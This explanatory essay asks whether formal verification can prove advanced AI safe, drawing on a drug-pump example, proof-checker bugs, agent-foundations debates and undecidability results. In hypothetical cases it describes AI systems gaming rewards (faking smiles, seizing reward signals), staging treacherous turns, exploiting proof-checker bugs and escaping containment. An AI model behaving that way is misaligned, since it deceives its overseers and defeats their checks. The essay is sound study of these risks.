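# Whether the Safety of Transformative Technologies Can Be Proved, and What Is Left to Qualitative Judgement

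## What a proof of safety establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a system, as its engineers have modelled it, satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model covers. Engineers already use it on some software whose failure could kill people. Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether it can also show that a far more powerful technology, chiefly advanced AI, is safe before anyone uses it. Supporters hold that the stakes are high enough to require a proof, or at least a proved limit on the probability of disaster. Sceptics answer that nobody can describe harm, or the world in which an AI system acts, precisely enough for such a proof to mean much. They expect the decision whether to use the technology to rest largely on qualitative judgement, meaning a reasoned assessment backed by neither a proof nor a calculated probability.

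Much of this disagreement turns on what a proof of safety would be a proof *of*.

### Testing some cases and proving all of them

Most confidence in software comes from running it. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma et al., 2026), a paper on medical-device software, describes the program that drives an artificial heart. The program must sound an alarm when something goes wrong, switch to a backup if the main computer breaks down, and never stop the pump while any power source is available. Engineers can test each of these behaviours on inputs they choose, but the inputs nobody thought to choose stay unexamined, and those are the dangerous ones in a device that runs for months inside a patient. A proof covers every execution that the specification allows. The specification is the precise statement of the property to be proved. If the property fails, a tool can often return a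 counterexample, which is the exact sequence of inputs that leads to the failure.

Several of the paper's authors work for companies that do verification, and some of its claims are sweeping. At one point the paper states that formal verification covers every scenario, "leaving nothing to chance". A later passage is more careful and says that a proof is only as meaningful as the requirements and the model it rests on.

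Proofs about real software run to thousands of lines, more than people can reliably check by eye. A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Rocq, that checks each step of a formal proof. The first, Automath, dates from 1967, and Rocq (formerly Coq) from 1984. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking and, according to The Lean Language Reference, nothing else. A proof can therefore come from a careless person or a machine, because the kernel is meant to reject any step that breaks the rules. Such checking matters more now that AI systems write proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof written by hand had taken several months.

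Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, writes that a proof assistant reduces the question of whether a proof is correct to two smaller ones: whether the formal statement is the one people take it to be, and whether the kernel accepted the proof. People still have to read the statement to answer the first question, and that reading is short, though not always easy. Schiller examines the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that L. Alpöge released in November 2026. The proof fills 175,187 files, but the statement at the top takes a few lines, and Schiller could confirm that it is the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. Readers of *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) likewise need to audit only 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the whole, to know what the project proved.

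### A drug pump with a proof

Suppose a pump delivers a drug in separate doses. Its controller keeps a recorded total *r*, in millilitres, of what the pump has delivered since a nurse last reset it. When a request for a dose of *d* ml arrives, the controller computes *r* + *d*. If the sum is at most 10, the pump runs until its flow sensor has registered *d* ml, and *r* + *d* becomes the new total. Otherwise, the pump delivers nothing and the total stays at *r*. The specification is that *r* never exceeds 10.

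The proof is by induction. Just after a reset, *r* is 0, so the property holds. Suppose it holds before a request for a dose *d*. If *r* + *d* is at most 10, it becomes the new total, so the property still holds. If *r* + *d* is more than 10, the total keeps its old value, which was already at most 10. The property therefore holds after any number of requests, of any sizes, in any order. A tester could request 4 ml three times and see the pump block the third dose, but even after a million other sequences, some would remain untested.

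If the flow sensor reads 20% low, it registers 0.8 ml for every millilitre that passes. By the time it has registered 10 ml, the pump has delivered 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 ml. The recorded total is still within the 10 ml limit, so the theorem holds, but the patient has received 25% more than the limit.

The proof is correct, but it is about a number in the controller's memory, and only the sensor connects that number to the patient. Drawing a conclusion about the patient requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of a system's surroundings and its effects on them. Anyone who read the theorem as a fact about the patient was using a very simple world model, in which the delivered volume equals the recorded volume.

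A better theorem includes the sensor in the model. If the sensor under-reads by at most a fraction *e*, the delivered volume is at most 10 / (1 − *e*) ml. A designer who wants to tolerate errors of up to 20% can lower the threshold from 10 to 8, because 8 / 0.8 = 10, and can then prove that the patient never receives more than 10 ml. This proof assumes that the sensor never under-reads by more than 20%, which somebody has to support by calibrating sensors.

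Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) present a more realistic version in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. A neural network chooses the doses, and the theorem is that the drug's concentration in a modelled patient never exceeds a safe level, however long treatment lasts. The proof is again by induction on doses. Whenever a dose is due, the concentration already in the blood plus the peak the new dose will add must stay within the safe level. A specialised solver verified that the network always meets this condition, and a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines showed that the condition is enough to keep the concentration safe throughout treatment.

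Their world model is a standard equation that treats the body as a single volume of blood, with fixed rates of absorption and elimination. It also requires doses to be far enough apart that the drug concentration stops rising before the next one. The model does not cover a patient whose kidneys fail during treatment. The same paper works through an older theorem with explicit premises, which shows that a car in a crosswind never leaves the road if the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

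### Four claims in one

Anyone who calls the pump "proved safe" is claiming that the property is the right one, that the specification states that property, that the system meets the specification, and that the model fits the world. The induction proves only that the system meets the specification.

Deciding whether this is the right property to prove for the pump requires medical knowledge. Ten millilitres may be too much for a small child. A maximum dose also does not prevent underdosing, since a pump that never delivers anything meets the specification but leaves the patient in pain.

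Suppose the doctors do agree that the pump should deliver at most 10 ml in any 24 hours. The specification above does not state this limit, because it has no clock. If a nurse resets the counter at noon, the pump can deliver 20 ml that day without violating the specification. Requirements for real pumps do include time. In a scenario from *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (2024), the prescription allows two and a half patient-requested doses in four hours, and the pump has to deny the third request.

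Errors of this kind are easy to make even when the intended meaning is exact. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function called "inc" that should add one to a number but subtracts one instead. The function is provably correct because its specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) checked for such errors in five widely used collections of mathematics problems written in Lean, together with their variants, about 10,000 problem statements in all. Automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings, and for 398 of them produced a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong, for instance that the statement was false or that its premises contradicted each other. Many findings recur across copies of the same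 collection, so the total is not an error rate. One common trap is that subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. These were mostly textbook and competition problems, and "does no serious harm" is unlikely to be easier to state formally. *ProofVMM* (2026) also cites a proof that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formal statement preserves the meaning of the informal one.

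Even the proof's conclusion, that the system meets the specification, depends on certain conditions. The induction was about a rule written in English, and the code may not follow that rule. If the programmer stored the total in whole millilitres and rounded each dose down, a run of 0.9 ml doses would leave the recorded total at zero and the pump would never stop. Proving the code itself correct removes that gap, but the result still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not check but that must be right for its conclusion to hold. For the pump, the trusted base includes the processor, the proof assistant and probably the compiler that turned the code into machine instructions. In the drug-dosing proof by Daggitt and colleagues, it includes the solver that examined the neural network, because Rocq does not recheck the solver's answer.

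Proof assistants have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describe one, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement past the kernel. A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, had passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of an independently written one. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, two unrelated bugs were involved. In September, The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, all now closed, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

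The September bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so an honest mistake would not have triggered them. But an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might trigger bugs like these. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a different Lean bug, since fixed, that at least three supposed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on.

Still, a proof's assumptions are probably a greater concern than the proof checker. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, list what the proof assumes, including that the hardware works and that some hand-written assembly code is correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof.

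The remaining question is whether the model fits the world, and the pump failed because its model did not. Evidence of fit comes from calibration, inspection and experience in use, and it can become outdated, as when a sensor that was accurate in the factory drifts. Computer Things notes that software has the same problem, because memory, hardware and outside services can all change after the proof is finished, so verification has to be repeated.

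The claims are not sharply distinct. One engineer might blame the pump's overdose on a bad model of the sensor, and another on a specification that referred to recorded volume instead of delivered volume. Either diagnosis is acceptable as long as someone checks whether the recorded volume matches what the patient received.

### Three things people call a guarantee

The word "guarantee" can mean three different things. One is certainty about the world, such as certainty that no patient on this pump will ever receive more than 10 ml. Mathematics cannot provide that, and seL4's developers acknowledge this limit in their own proof. A cosmic ray striking the memory could make the system behave in a way the proof rules out.

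Another is certainty relative to a model. In every sequence of requests that the model allows, the total stays at or below 10. Formal verification ordinarily establishes this kind of claim, which, given the model, is as certain as any other mathematical result.

The remaining sense is a quantitative guarantee, which is a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to a stated world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) allows for both attainable kinds when it describes research on AI systems that are guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes equipping AI systems with such guarantees, also defines them relative to a model of the world.

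A bound on a probability can account for failures that an all-or-nothing theorem assumes never happen. For the pump with its threshold lowered to 8 ml, suppose the chance that the sensor under-reads by more than 20% in any one treatment is at most 1 in 100,000. The chance that the patient receives more than 10 ml is then also at most 1 in 100,000. Over a thousand treatments, the chance of at least one such overdose is at most a thousand times that, or 1%, whether or not the failures are independent.

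The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the figure of 1 in 100,000, which has to come from bench tests, the manufacturer's records or somebody's estimate. The theorem would still be valid if the true figure were 1 in 100, but a hospital could then expect a sensor bad enough to allow an overdose in about ten of those thousand treatments.

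## Arguments over whether advanced AI needs more than qualitative reasoning

Designers of a drug pump can hope to list most of the ways it might fail, because the pump does not search for new ways to deliver a drug. An advanced AI system would search for ways to reach its goal and might find some its designers never considered. Since the 2000s, researchers in agent foundations, the study of idealised systems that reason and act, have argued over whether informal reasoning could ever justify switching such a system on. The dispute developed around the Singularity Institute, a small research group that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Both sides usually discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can.

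### An AI that makes people smile

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build that recogniser into more intelligent machines to generate their rewards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, criticised the plan twice in 2008, in *Magical Categories* and in an essay on qualitative strategies for making AI friendly.

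In the later essay, Yudkowsky guessed at the reasoning behind such plans: happier people smile more, and smiles reinforce whatever the AI was doing, so it does more of what makes people happy; happiness is good, so people should switch the AI on. Yudkowsky compared this to knowing that a higher flame boils water faster. Each step links an increase in one thing to an increase in another, without giving quantities. Such reasoning is enough for cooking because cooks can watch the pot and turn the flame down.

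Yudkowsky's objection comes down to five premises:

1. Each link describes what usually happens. Happiness is the usual cause of smiles, but there are others.
2. A system much more intelligent than people will find unusual ways to reach its goal, just as people found ways to get food other than hunting and gathering.
3. Some of those ways produce smiles without happiness. The AI might manufacture tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, or feed pictures of smiles to its own sensors.
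4. A weaker system cannot do these things. It gets smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes its tests.
5. By the time the system can do them, people may be unable to stop it.

If all five hold, neither the informal story nor a good test record is a reason to trust the machine once it becomes powerful.

Search processes far weaker than this already find loopholes. *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), Nate Soares's account of the institute's research method, gives an example. In 2002 two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One design had none of the capacitors that human designers rely on. Instead, its tracks acted as a radio receiver, picking up a signal from a nearby computer and amplifying it. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed this solution. The case supports the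 premise about unusual solutions but gives little support to the premises about hidden and unstoppable failure, since Bird and Layzell found the trick and it harmed nobody.

A designer might respond by rewarding happiness itself instead of smiles. The machine then needs the right concept of happiness, which examples alone do not determine. Suppose an image has only ten pixels, each black or white. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible images and 2^1,024 ways of sorting them into "happy" and "not happy". After people have labelled 100 different images, 2^924 of those sortings, or about 10^278, still fit every label. The machine's choice among them depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky warns that this bias may not match what the users had in mind. The mismatch might stay hidden until a powerful machine encounters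 something absent from its training.

Yudkowsky argues that giving a machine a perfect concept of happiness would not be enough. He imagines a parent whose daughter has left on a one-way voyage to a distant supercluster of galaxies. If her ship were lost, a machine designed only to promote happiness would have no reason to tell the parent. People also care about the truth and many other things, which designers would have to remember to include.

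Some critics found such scenarios incoherent. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discusses a similar story, in which an AI forcibly rewires everyone's brain to make them happy. Most people would think a human who proposed this was insane, so it seems odd to call the machine superintelligent. The usual answer is that a system can know what people want without caring about it. For example, the number of pieces on white squares changes throughout a chess game, but the chess computer Deep Blue had no reason to care about it.

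The critics still have a point, because today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can tell a happy person from a molecular smiley face without a set of labelled pictures. The worry that a machine would misunderstand the word "happiness" is therefore weaker than it was in 2008, but a machine could still understand the word and pursue something else.

### Learning from early systems

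Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, answered its supporters in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), an essay on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The "Scary Idea" is that building AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel could not find a clear argument for it, so he assembled one from four claims:

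- A mind picked at random would probably not care about people.
- Human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them may go badly wrong.
- An AGI is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene, an event known as a hard takeoff.
- A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved friendly would probably be fatal.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows if the claims are true. He found the claim about random minds plausible but had much less sympathy for the others. He wrote that human values have changed throughout history and seem fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until some AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.

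Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Any proof would rest on assumptions, and he was unsure who should judge whether they were reasonable. Physicists might revise the laws that the proof relies on. He considered "Friendliness" too nebulous to serve as a precise goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware must be partly unpredictable. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

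Goertzel recommended building early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics along with their abilities. These experiments would lead to a theory. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013) adds that, if progress is slow enough, early systems might help people work out how to make later ones safe.

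This has happened to some extent. Developers have released many generations of increasingly capable AI systems and have learned a good deal by studying them. But Yudkowsky's argument is consistent with weak systems behaving well. Goertzel has to assume that what people learn from early systems will stay true of stronger ones. Gradual progress makes this assumption more plausible, because each new system is only a little stronger than the last one studied, but it does not rule out a threshold beyond which a system can do things none of its predecessors could.

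Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to relying on proof at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) asked readers to suppose that the institute has built an AGI, along with a formal argument that the AGI's goals are friendly. The institute believes the argument is airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe at more than 90% if the institute then switched the AGI on.

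He admitted that he had no tight argument for this, so the figure mainly reflects how strongly he felt. Besides mistakes in the proof or the specification, he feared that the intended values might be disastrous in a way nobody had foreseen, or that the AGI's picture of the world might contain a flaw that appears only after the AGI has changed its surroundings. More generally, he argued that complex plans tend to fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that switching on the AGI would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

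Karnofsky's objection to relying on proofs is much like Yudkowsky's objection to relying on informal stories about an AI. An informal story fails in cases that its author did not foresee, but people with the same limited foresight also choose the premises of a proof.

Karnofsky wanted people to build AGI as a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it. Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that this sounds safe only when described in English. A programmer would have to turn "show the user a good plan" into a quantity for the program to maximise, and an obvious choice is the accuracy of what it tells the user. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer scores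 well because the prediction came true, and it meets the patient's request because the disease is gone at no expense.

In this exchange, mathematics serves to expose a danger rather than to prove a system safe. Yudkowsky's other example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. Hutter defined AIXI precisely enough for critics to work out that it would seize control of its own reward signal. By Yudkowsky's account, Hutter came to agree. Designers with vaguer proposals could always reply that they had meant something else.

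### What proof was meant to add

MIRI claimed less for proof than some of its critics supposed. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director at the time, used examples from cryptography in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) to show how proofs can fall short. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption system only if they could factor a large number, so its security depended on the assumption that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message. In 2007 a team published a "provably secure" digital signature scheme, but the four-page proof contained an error, and other researchers broke the scheme two years later.

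Muehlhauser concluded that no system can be provably secure, safe or friendly in the strongest sense. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues that mistakes in published proofs limit how much confidence any proof can give.

Suppose a proof puts the probability of disaster at one in a million, provided that the proof is correct and its premises are true. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a mistake in the proof or its premises, and that a mistake would raise the probability of disaster to 50%. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or just over 0.5%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible mistake, so proving a tighter bound would barely reduce it.

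Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's message on Friendly AI as "If we don’t prove it correct, it definitely won’t work." His examples support the modest claim that proofs add confidence, but they do not show that every unproved design must fail. In a note, he also suggested that developers might verify only the top control layer of an early AGI.

AI systems that rewrite themselves give a better reason for insisting on proof. Muehlhauser quotes a 2005 comment by Yudkowsky that a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, as long as the underlying logic is consistent. Weaker kinds of evidence become less reliable over many steps. If a system rewrites itself 10,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals, the goals survive with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Requiring a proof that each rewrite preserves the goals would stop these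 errors from accumulating, but it would also preserve any mistake in the original goals. It is a hard question whether a system can prove such things about its successors, partly because of a problem in logic called the Löbian obstacle.

By 2015 MIRI was describing its aim as understanding AI systems. It called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient", and argued that designers would also need to know how an AI's search for solutions works and why it should produce only acceptable ones.

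Soares illustrated the gap by imagining a computer the size of Jupiter, programmed to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even with that much computing power. The known brute-force methods use each hypothesis about the world only to predict what the machine's sensors will register. To count diamonds, the program has to identify carbon atoms in the world a hypothesis describes, and still identify them when it switches to a hypothesis in which atoms are made of smaller particles.

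He hoped for something like Claude Shannon's work on chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could not play the game. In 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play it perfectly by searching all possible moves. Practical programs cannot search that far, but they use the same basic idea, and one beat the world champion decades later. Comparable ideas about goals and world models would help designers see where an AI system might fail, but would not prove that it is safe.

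### Whether anyone can write safety down

Goertzel's complaint that friendliness is nebulous matters for formal verification, which needs a specification. Safety is *formally specifiable* if people can state it precisely in a form that software can use. It is *informally specifiable* if they can state it in mathematical or philosophical terms but cannot make that statement computable. It is *nonspecifiable* if nobody will ever be able to write it down. Formal verification can prove a system safe only if safety is formally specifiable.

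The drug pump's 10 ml limit is formally specifiable. Human values, as Goertzel describes them, are probably nonspecifiable, because they keep shifting and people know them mainly through experience and empathy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. This principle falls between the two categories, because it is clear enough to debate but nobody can yet write human preferences as a formula that a verifier could use.

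The line between formal and informal depends partly on the available tools. If formalising a property would take ten times more work than anyone can do, it is informal in practice, though better tools could change this.

Engineers can also specify only part of what they want. A bank might verify that its login page never leaks a password and leave the rest of the website unverified. Similarly, a developer could prove that the software around an AI model never grants it a certain permission, even if nobody can define "harm". Such a proof is valuable if the danger is a single breach that it rules out, but even flawless code might make little difference if the danger is the accumulated effect of millions of systems doing roughly what their buyers asked.

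### Doubts about a theory of agents

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led the work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, assessed the part of MIRI's research that MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". The aim was a complete and principled account of how a system should reason and make decisions, leaving efficiency aside. Dewey accepted much of the case for this research, agreeing that some design mistakes would be catastrophic and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if they cannot describe what it is doing well enough to be confident in it. But he gave only about a 10% chance that the research, even in a mature form, would significantly help anyone build such a system safely.

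Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning, such as AIXI, had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The research also had few strong advocates among AI researchers, and the outside experts who reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy were mostly unimpressed.

Dewey saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when unsure. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people would endorse. He also borrowed an argument from the researcher Paul Christiano, who held that a system needs only a vague understanding of human wishes, not a perfect one, to know that users do not want to be killed.

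In reply, Soares wrote that he did not expect AGI code to need a proof of safety before it was worth running. He thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that did not work, or else one so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to deploy it. He was more worried about small early choices that are hard to reverse, such as the C programming language's way of marking the end of a piece of text, which dates from the early 1970s and still causes security holes. This position is much milder than the 2013 slogan. Soares and Dewey both wanted grounds for confidence, but disagreed over whether a theory of ideal agents was likely to provide them.

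In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, traced his scepticism about such theories to a disagreement over what he called "realism about rationality". A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, a simple quantity that physicists can define exactly and prove theorems about. Ngo expected it to be more like evolutionary fitness, because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. Fitness is just as central to biology, but it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its environment, so biologists can't write down a simple equation for it. If Ngo is right, researchers may learn little about real AI systems from theorems about ideal agents.

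Defenders of MIRI's research answered that it does not depend on intelligence being exactly calculable, as momentum is. Biologists find fitness worth studying even though they cannot calculate it exactly, and a theory of agents might similarly sort AI systems into broad types. Sceptics replied that engineers have built far more on physics than on the mathematics of fitness, including satellite navigation, which depends on relativity. By this point both sides were defending a form of qualitative judgement, but MIRI's supporters wanted to base it on theory and their critics on experience with existing systems.

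Ngo later restated the disagreement as one about how much people can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AGIs they have reason to worry about. Despite his doubts, he signed an offer to do agent foundations research at an organisation called Resolution, which later withdrew it for reasons unrelated to the research, as he describes in *Richard Ngo’s Shortform*.

### The argument from precedent

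People who see no need to prove that advanced AI is safe often argue that nobody proved aircraft or vaccines were safe before using them, and that AI should be no different.

The argument is incomplete because past technologies are a guide to AI only if AI shares whatever made it tolerable to use them without a proof of safety. The missing premises are that trial and error can make a technology acceptably safe if people can survive, notice and correct its failures, and that AI's failures will meet all three conditions. From these premises, it would follow that AI does not need a proof.

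Yudkowsky denies that every failure would be survivable. A superintelligence that shared only some human values might destroy everything else people care about, and nobody would get a second try. The argument depends on every failure being survivable, because a technology can fail harmlessly thousands of times and then fatally once. Showing that most AI failures are far less serious, as Soares himself expected, would therefore not be enough.

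The smile-seeking AI is a counterexample to the premise that failures are visible, because it behaves well while it is weak. Dewey thought it more likely that at least some informative failures would appear early, but conceded that others would not, especially "treacherous turns", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. Even if studying weak systems reveals some failures, it cannot rule out hidden ones.

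Whether people can correct a failure depends on how much time and control they have. Goertzel expected humanity to have time to stop and think, and Karnofsky's tool would leave every decision to its user. A hard takeoff would eliminate that time. People could also lose control slowly, by coming to depend on AI products and getting worse at supervising them.

In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that nations, charities and parents all try to pass on their values, with limited success, and suggested that this was relevant to AI. Yudkowsky replied that a programmer controls every initial 1 and 0 in an AI, and could prove that its goals survive self-modification. He compared Hanson's argument to doubting that a space shuttle could reach the Moon because no horse has ever jumped more than a few metres. His reply is less convincing today, because developers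 train neural networks on data and do not choose the millions of numbers inside them. Their position is closer to a parent's than Yudkowsky assumed. This makes proof harder to obtain, and because parents have had limited success, the comparison with them is not reassuring either.

Rejecting the argument from precedent does not establish that AI needs a proof of safety. If a failure could be fatal, hidden or irreversible, people need strong grounds for confidence before they go ahead, but Karnofsky doubted that an untested proof would provide them. Anyone who accepts both his argument and Yudkowsky's can conclude that nobody should build the system yet.

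Yudkowsky had once intended to build an AGI himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes realising that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." He and Soares now argue that no one is ready. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everybody, because developers grow these systems through training without understanding what they get. Above all, they demand an international halt to superintelligence development.

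## Theorems on what can be proved about programs and agents

No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. This follows from a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Several recent papers draw conclusions from it about advanced AI, some of which go further than the mathematics supports.

### From halting to forbidden actions

Turing asked whether a procedure could determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops (halts) or runs forever. Suppose such a checker exists. A programmer can then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

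The same limit applies to forbidden actions. Let the forbidden action be opening a safe, and suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever does so. To find out whether some program M halts, seal M off so that it cannot open the safe itself, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run M.
2. Open the safe.

The new program reaches its second step only if M halts, so it opens the safe exactly when M halts. The checker's result for the safe would therefore show whether M halts. Since M could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

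In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose that a program that runs forever without doing anything visible lacks the property, and let Q be any program that has it. To test whether M halts, we can write a program that runs M out of sight and then behaves exactly like Q. This program has the property if M halts and lacks it if M never halts, because then it does nothing visible. A checker for the property would again solve the halting problem. (If the do-nothing program has the property, the argument works with a Q that lacks it.) Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which we can check by counting.

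### Applying the theorem to superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied this argument to AI by replacing "open the safe" with "harm humans". Even if harm could be defined exactly, no procedure could decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm anyone.

A superintelligent machine would be only one program, though, so the paper assumes that the machine could simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, could contain any program. Predicting what the machine will do with a given input is then as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

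Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, they argued, engineers need to understand the particular program they are building, not every possible program. They also rejected the assumption about simulation. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose which ones to carry out, and designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

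This is a good answer to the theorem. A machine could even run arbitrary programs safely if it ran them in isolation and released only results that passed a reliable check. Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the machine to programs that people can verify, but rejected the idea because a machine meant to solve problems such as epidemics and poverty would need a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation. However, some programs written in such languages can be verified. The verified seL4 kernel, for example, is written in C, which is usually treated as Turing-complete. Whether engineers could do the same for a superintelligence is a practical question, and CSER conceded that such systems might be too complex to predict in practice.

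### An easy program and a hard one

The difference between one program and all programs is clearer with an example. This program runs forever:

```
n = 4
repeat forever:
    if n is odd, open the safe
    add 2 to n
```

It never opens the safe, and the proof is a short induction like the one for the drug pump. *n* starts at 4, which is even. Adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, so *n* is never odd.

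Now change one line:

```
n = 4
repeat forever:
    if n is not the sum of two primes, open the safe
    add 2 to n
```

This program is safe only if every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. That is Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody had proved when *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle) used it as an example in November 2026. The conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, so no test that anyone could run today is likely to catch the program opening the safe. A proof that the program never opens the safe would also prove the conjecture.

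An engineer who wants the safe to stay shut can write the first program. Code is rarely useful if its safety depends on an unsolved problem in number theory, and CSER noted that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

A verifier, a procedure that checks a system against a specification, can also avoid Turing's limit by sometimes returning "cannot tell". A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification. One very simple sound verifier approves a program only if its text contains no instruction to open the safe, and returns "cannot tell" otherwise. It fails to approve the odd-number program, even though that program is safe. A better verifier, which searches for simple proofs by induction, would approve it.

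Some safe programs will always be left out, and how much this matters depends on how many. Pérez-Acle found that the text-reading rule approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Engineers accept this limitation in practice. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, the programmer has to find a proof and supply it with the program, and the receiving computer only has to check it, which is usually easier.

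Designers can also build large systems out of parts they have already verified. Melo, Máximo and colleagues observed in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that if the basic parts have a property, and every permitted way of combining them preserves it, then everything built from them has it too. Designers can therefore build infinitely many provably aligned systems, even though no general method can check whether an arbitrary system is aligned.

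Melo and colleagues also proposed an output filter. A judge function, a program that encodes what people want, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every output then passes the judge by construction. An AI that never finishes its computation would leave nothing to judge, so they would force it to halt after a set number of steps. Somebody must still write the judge function, which is the specification problem again, and find a default that really is harmless. For a car on a motorway, there may be no harmless default. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many acceptable outputs.

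### What finite evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle's theorem concerns a gatekeeper that decides whether an AI assistant's programs may run. It assumes that the programs are written in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. It also assumes that the gatekeeper's rules concern only what a program visibly does, and that every verdict rests on finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

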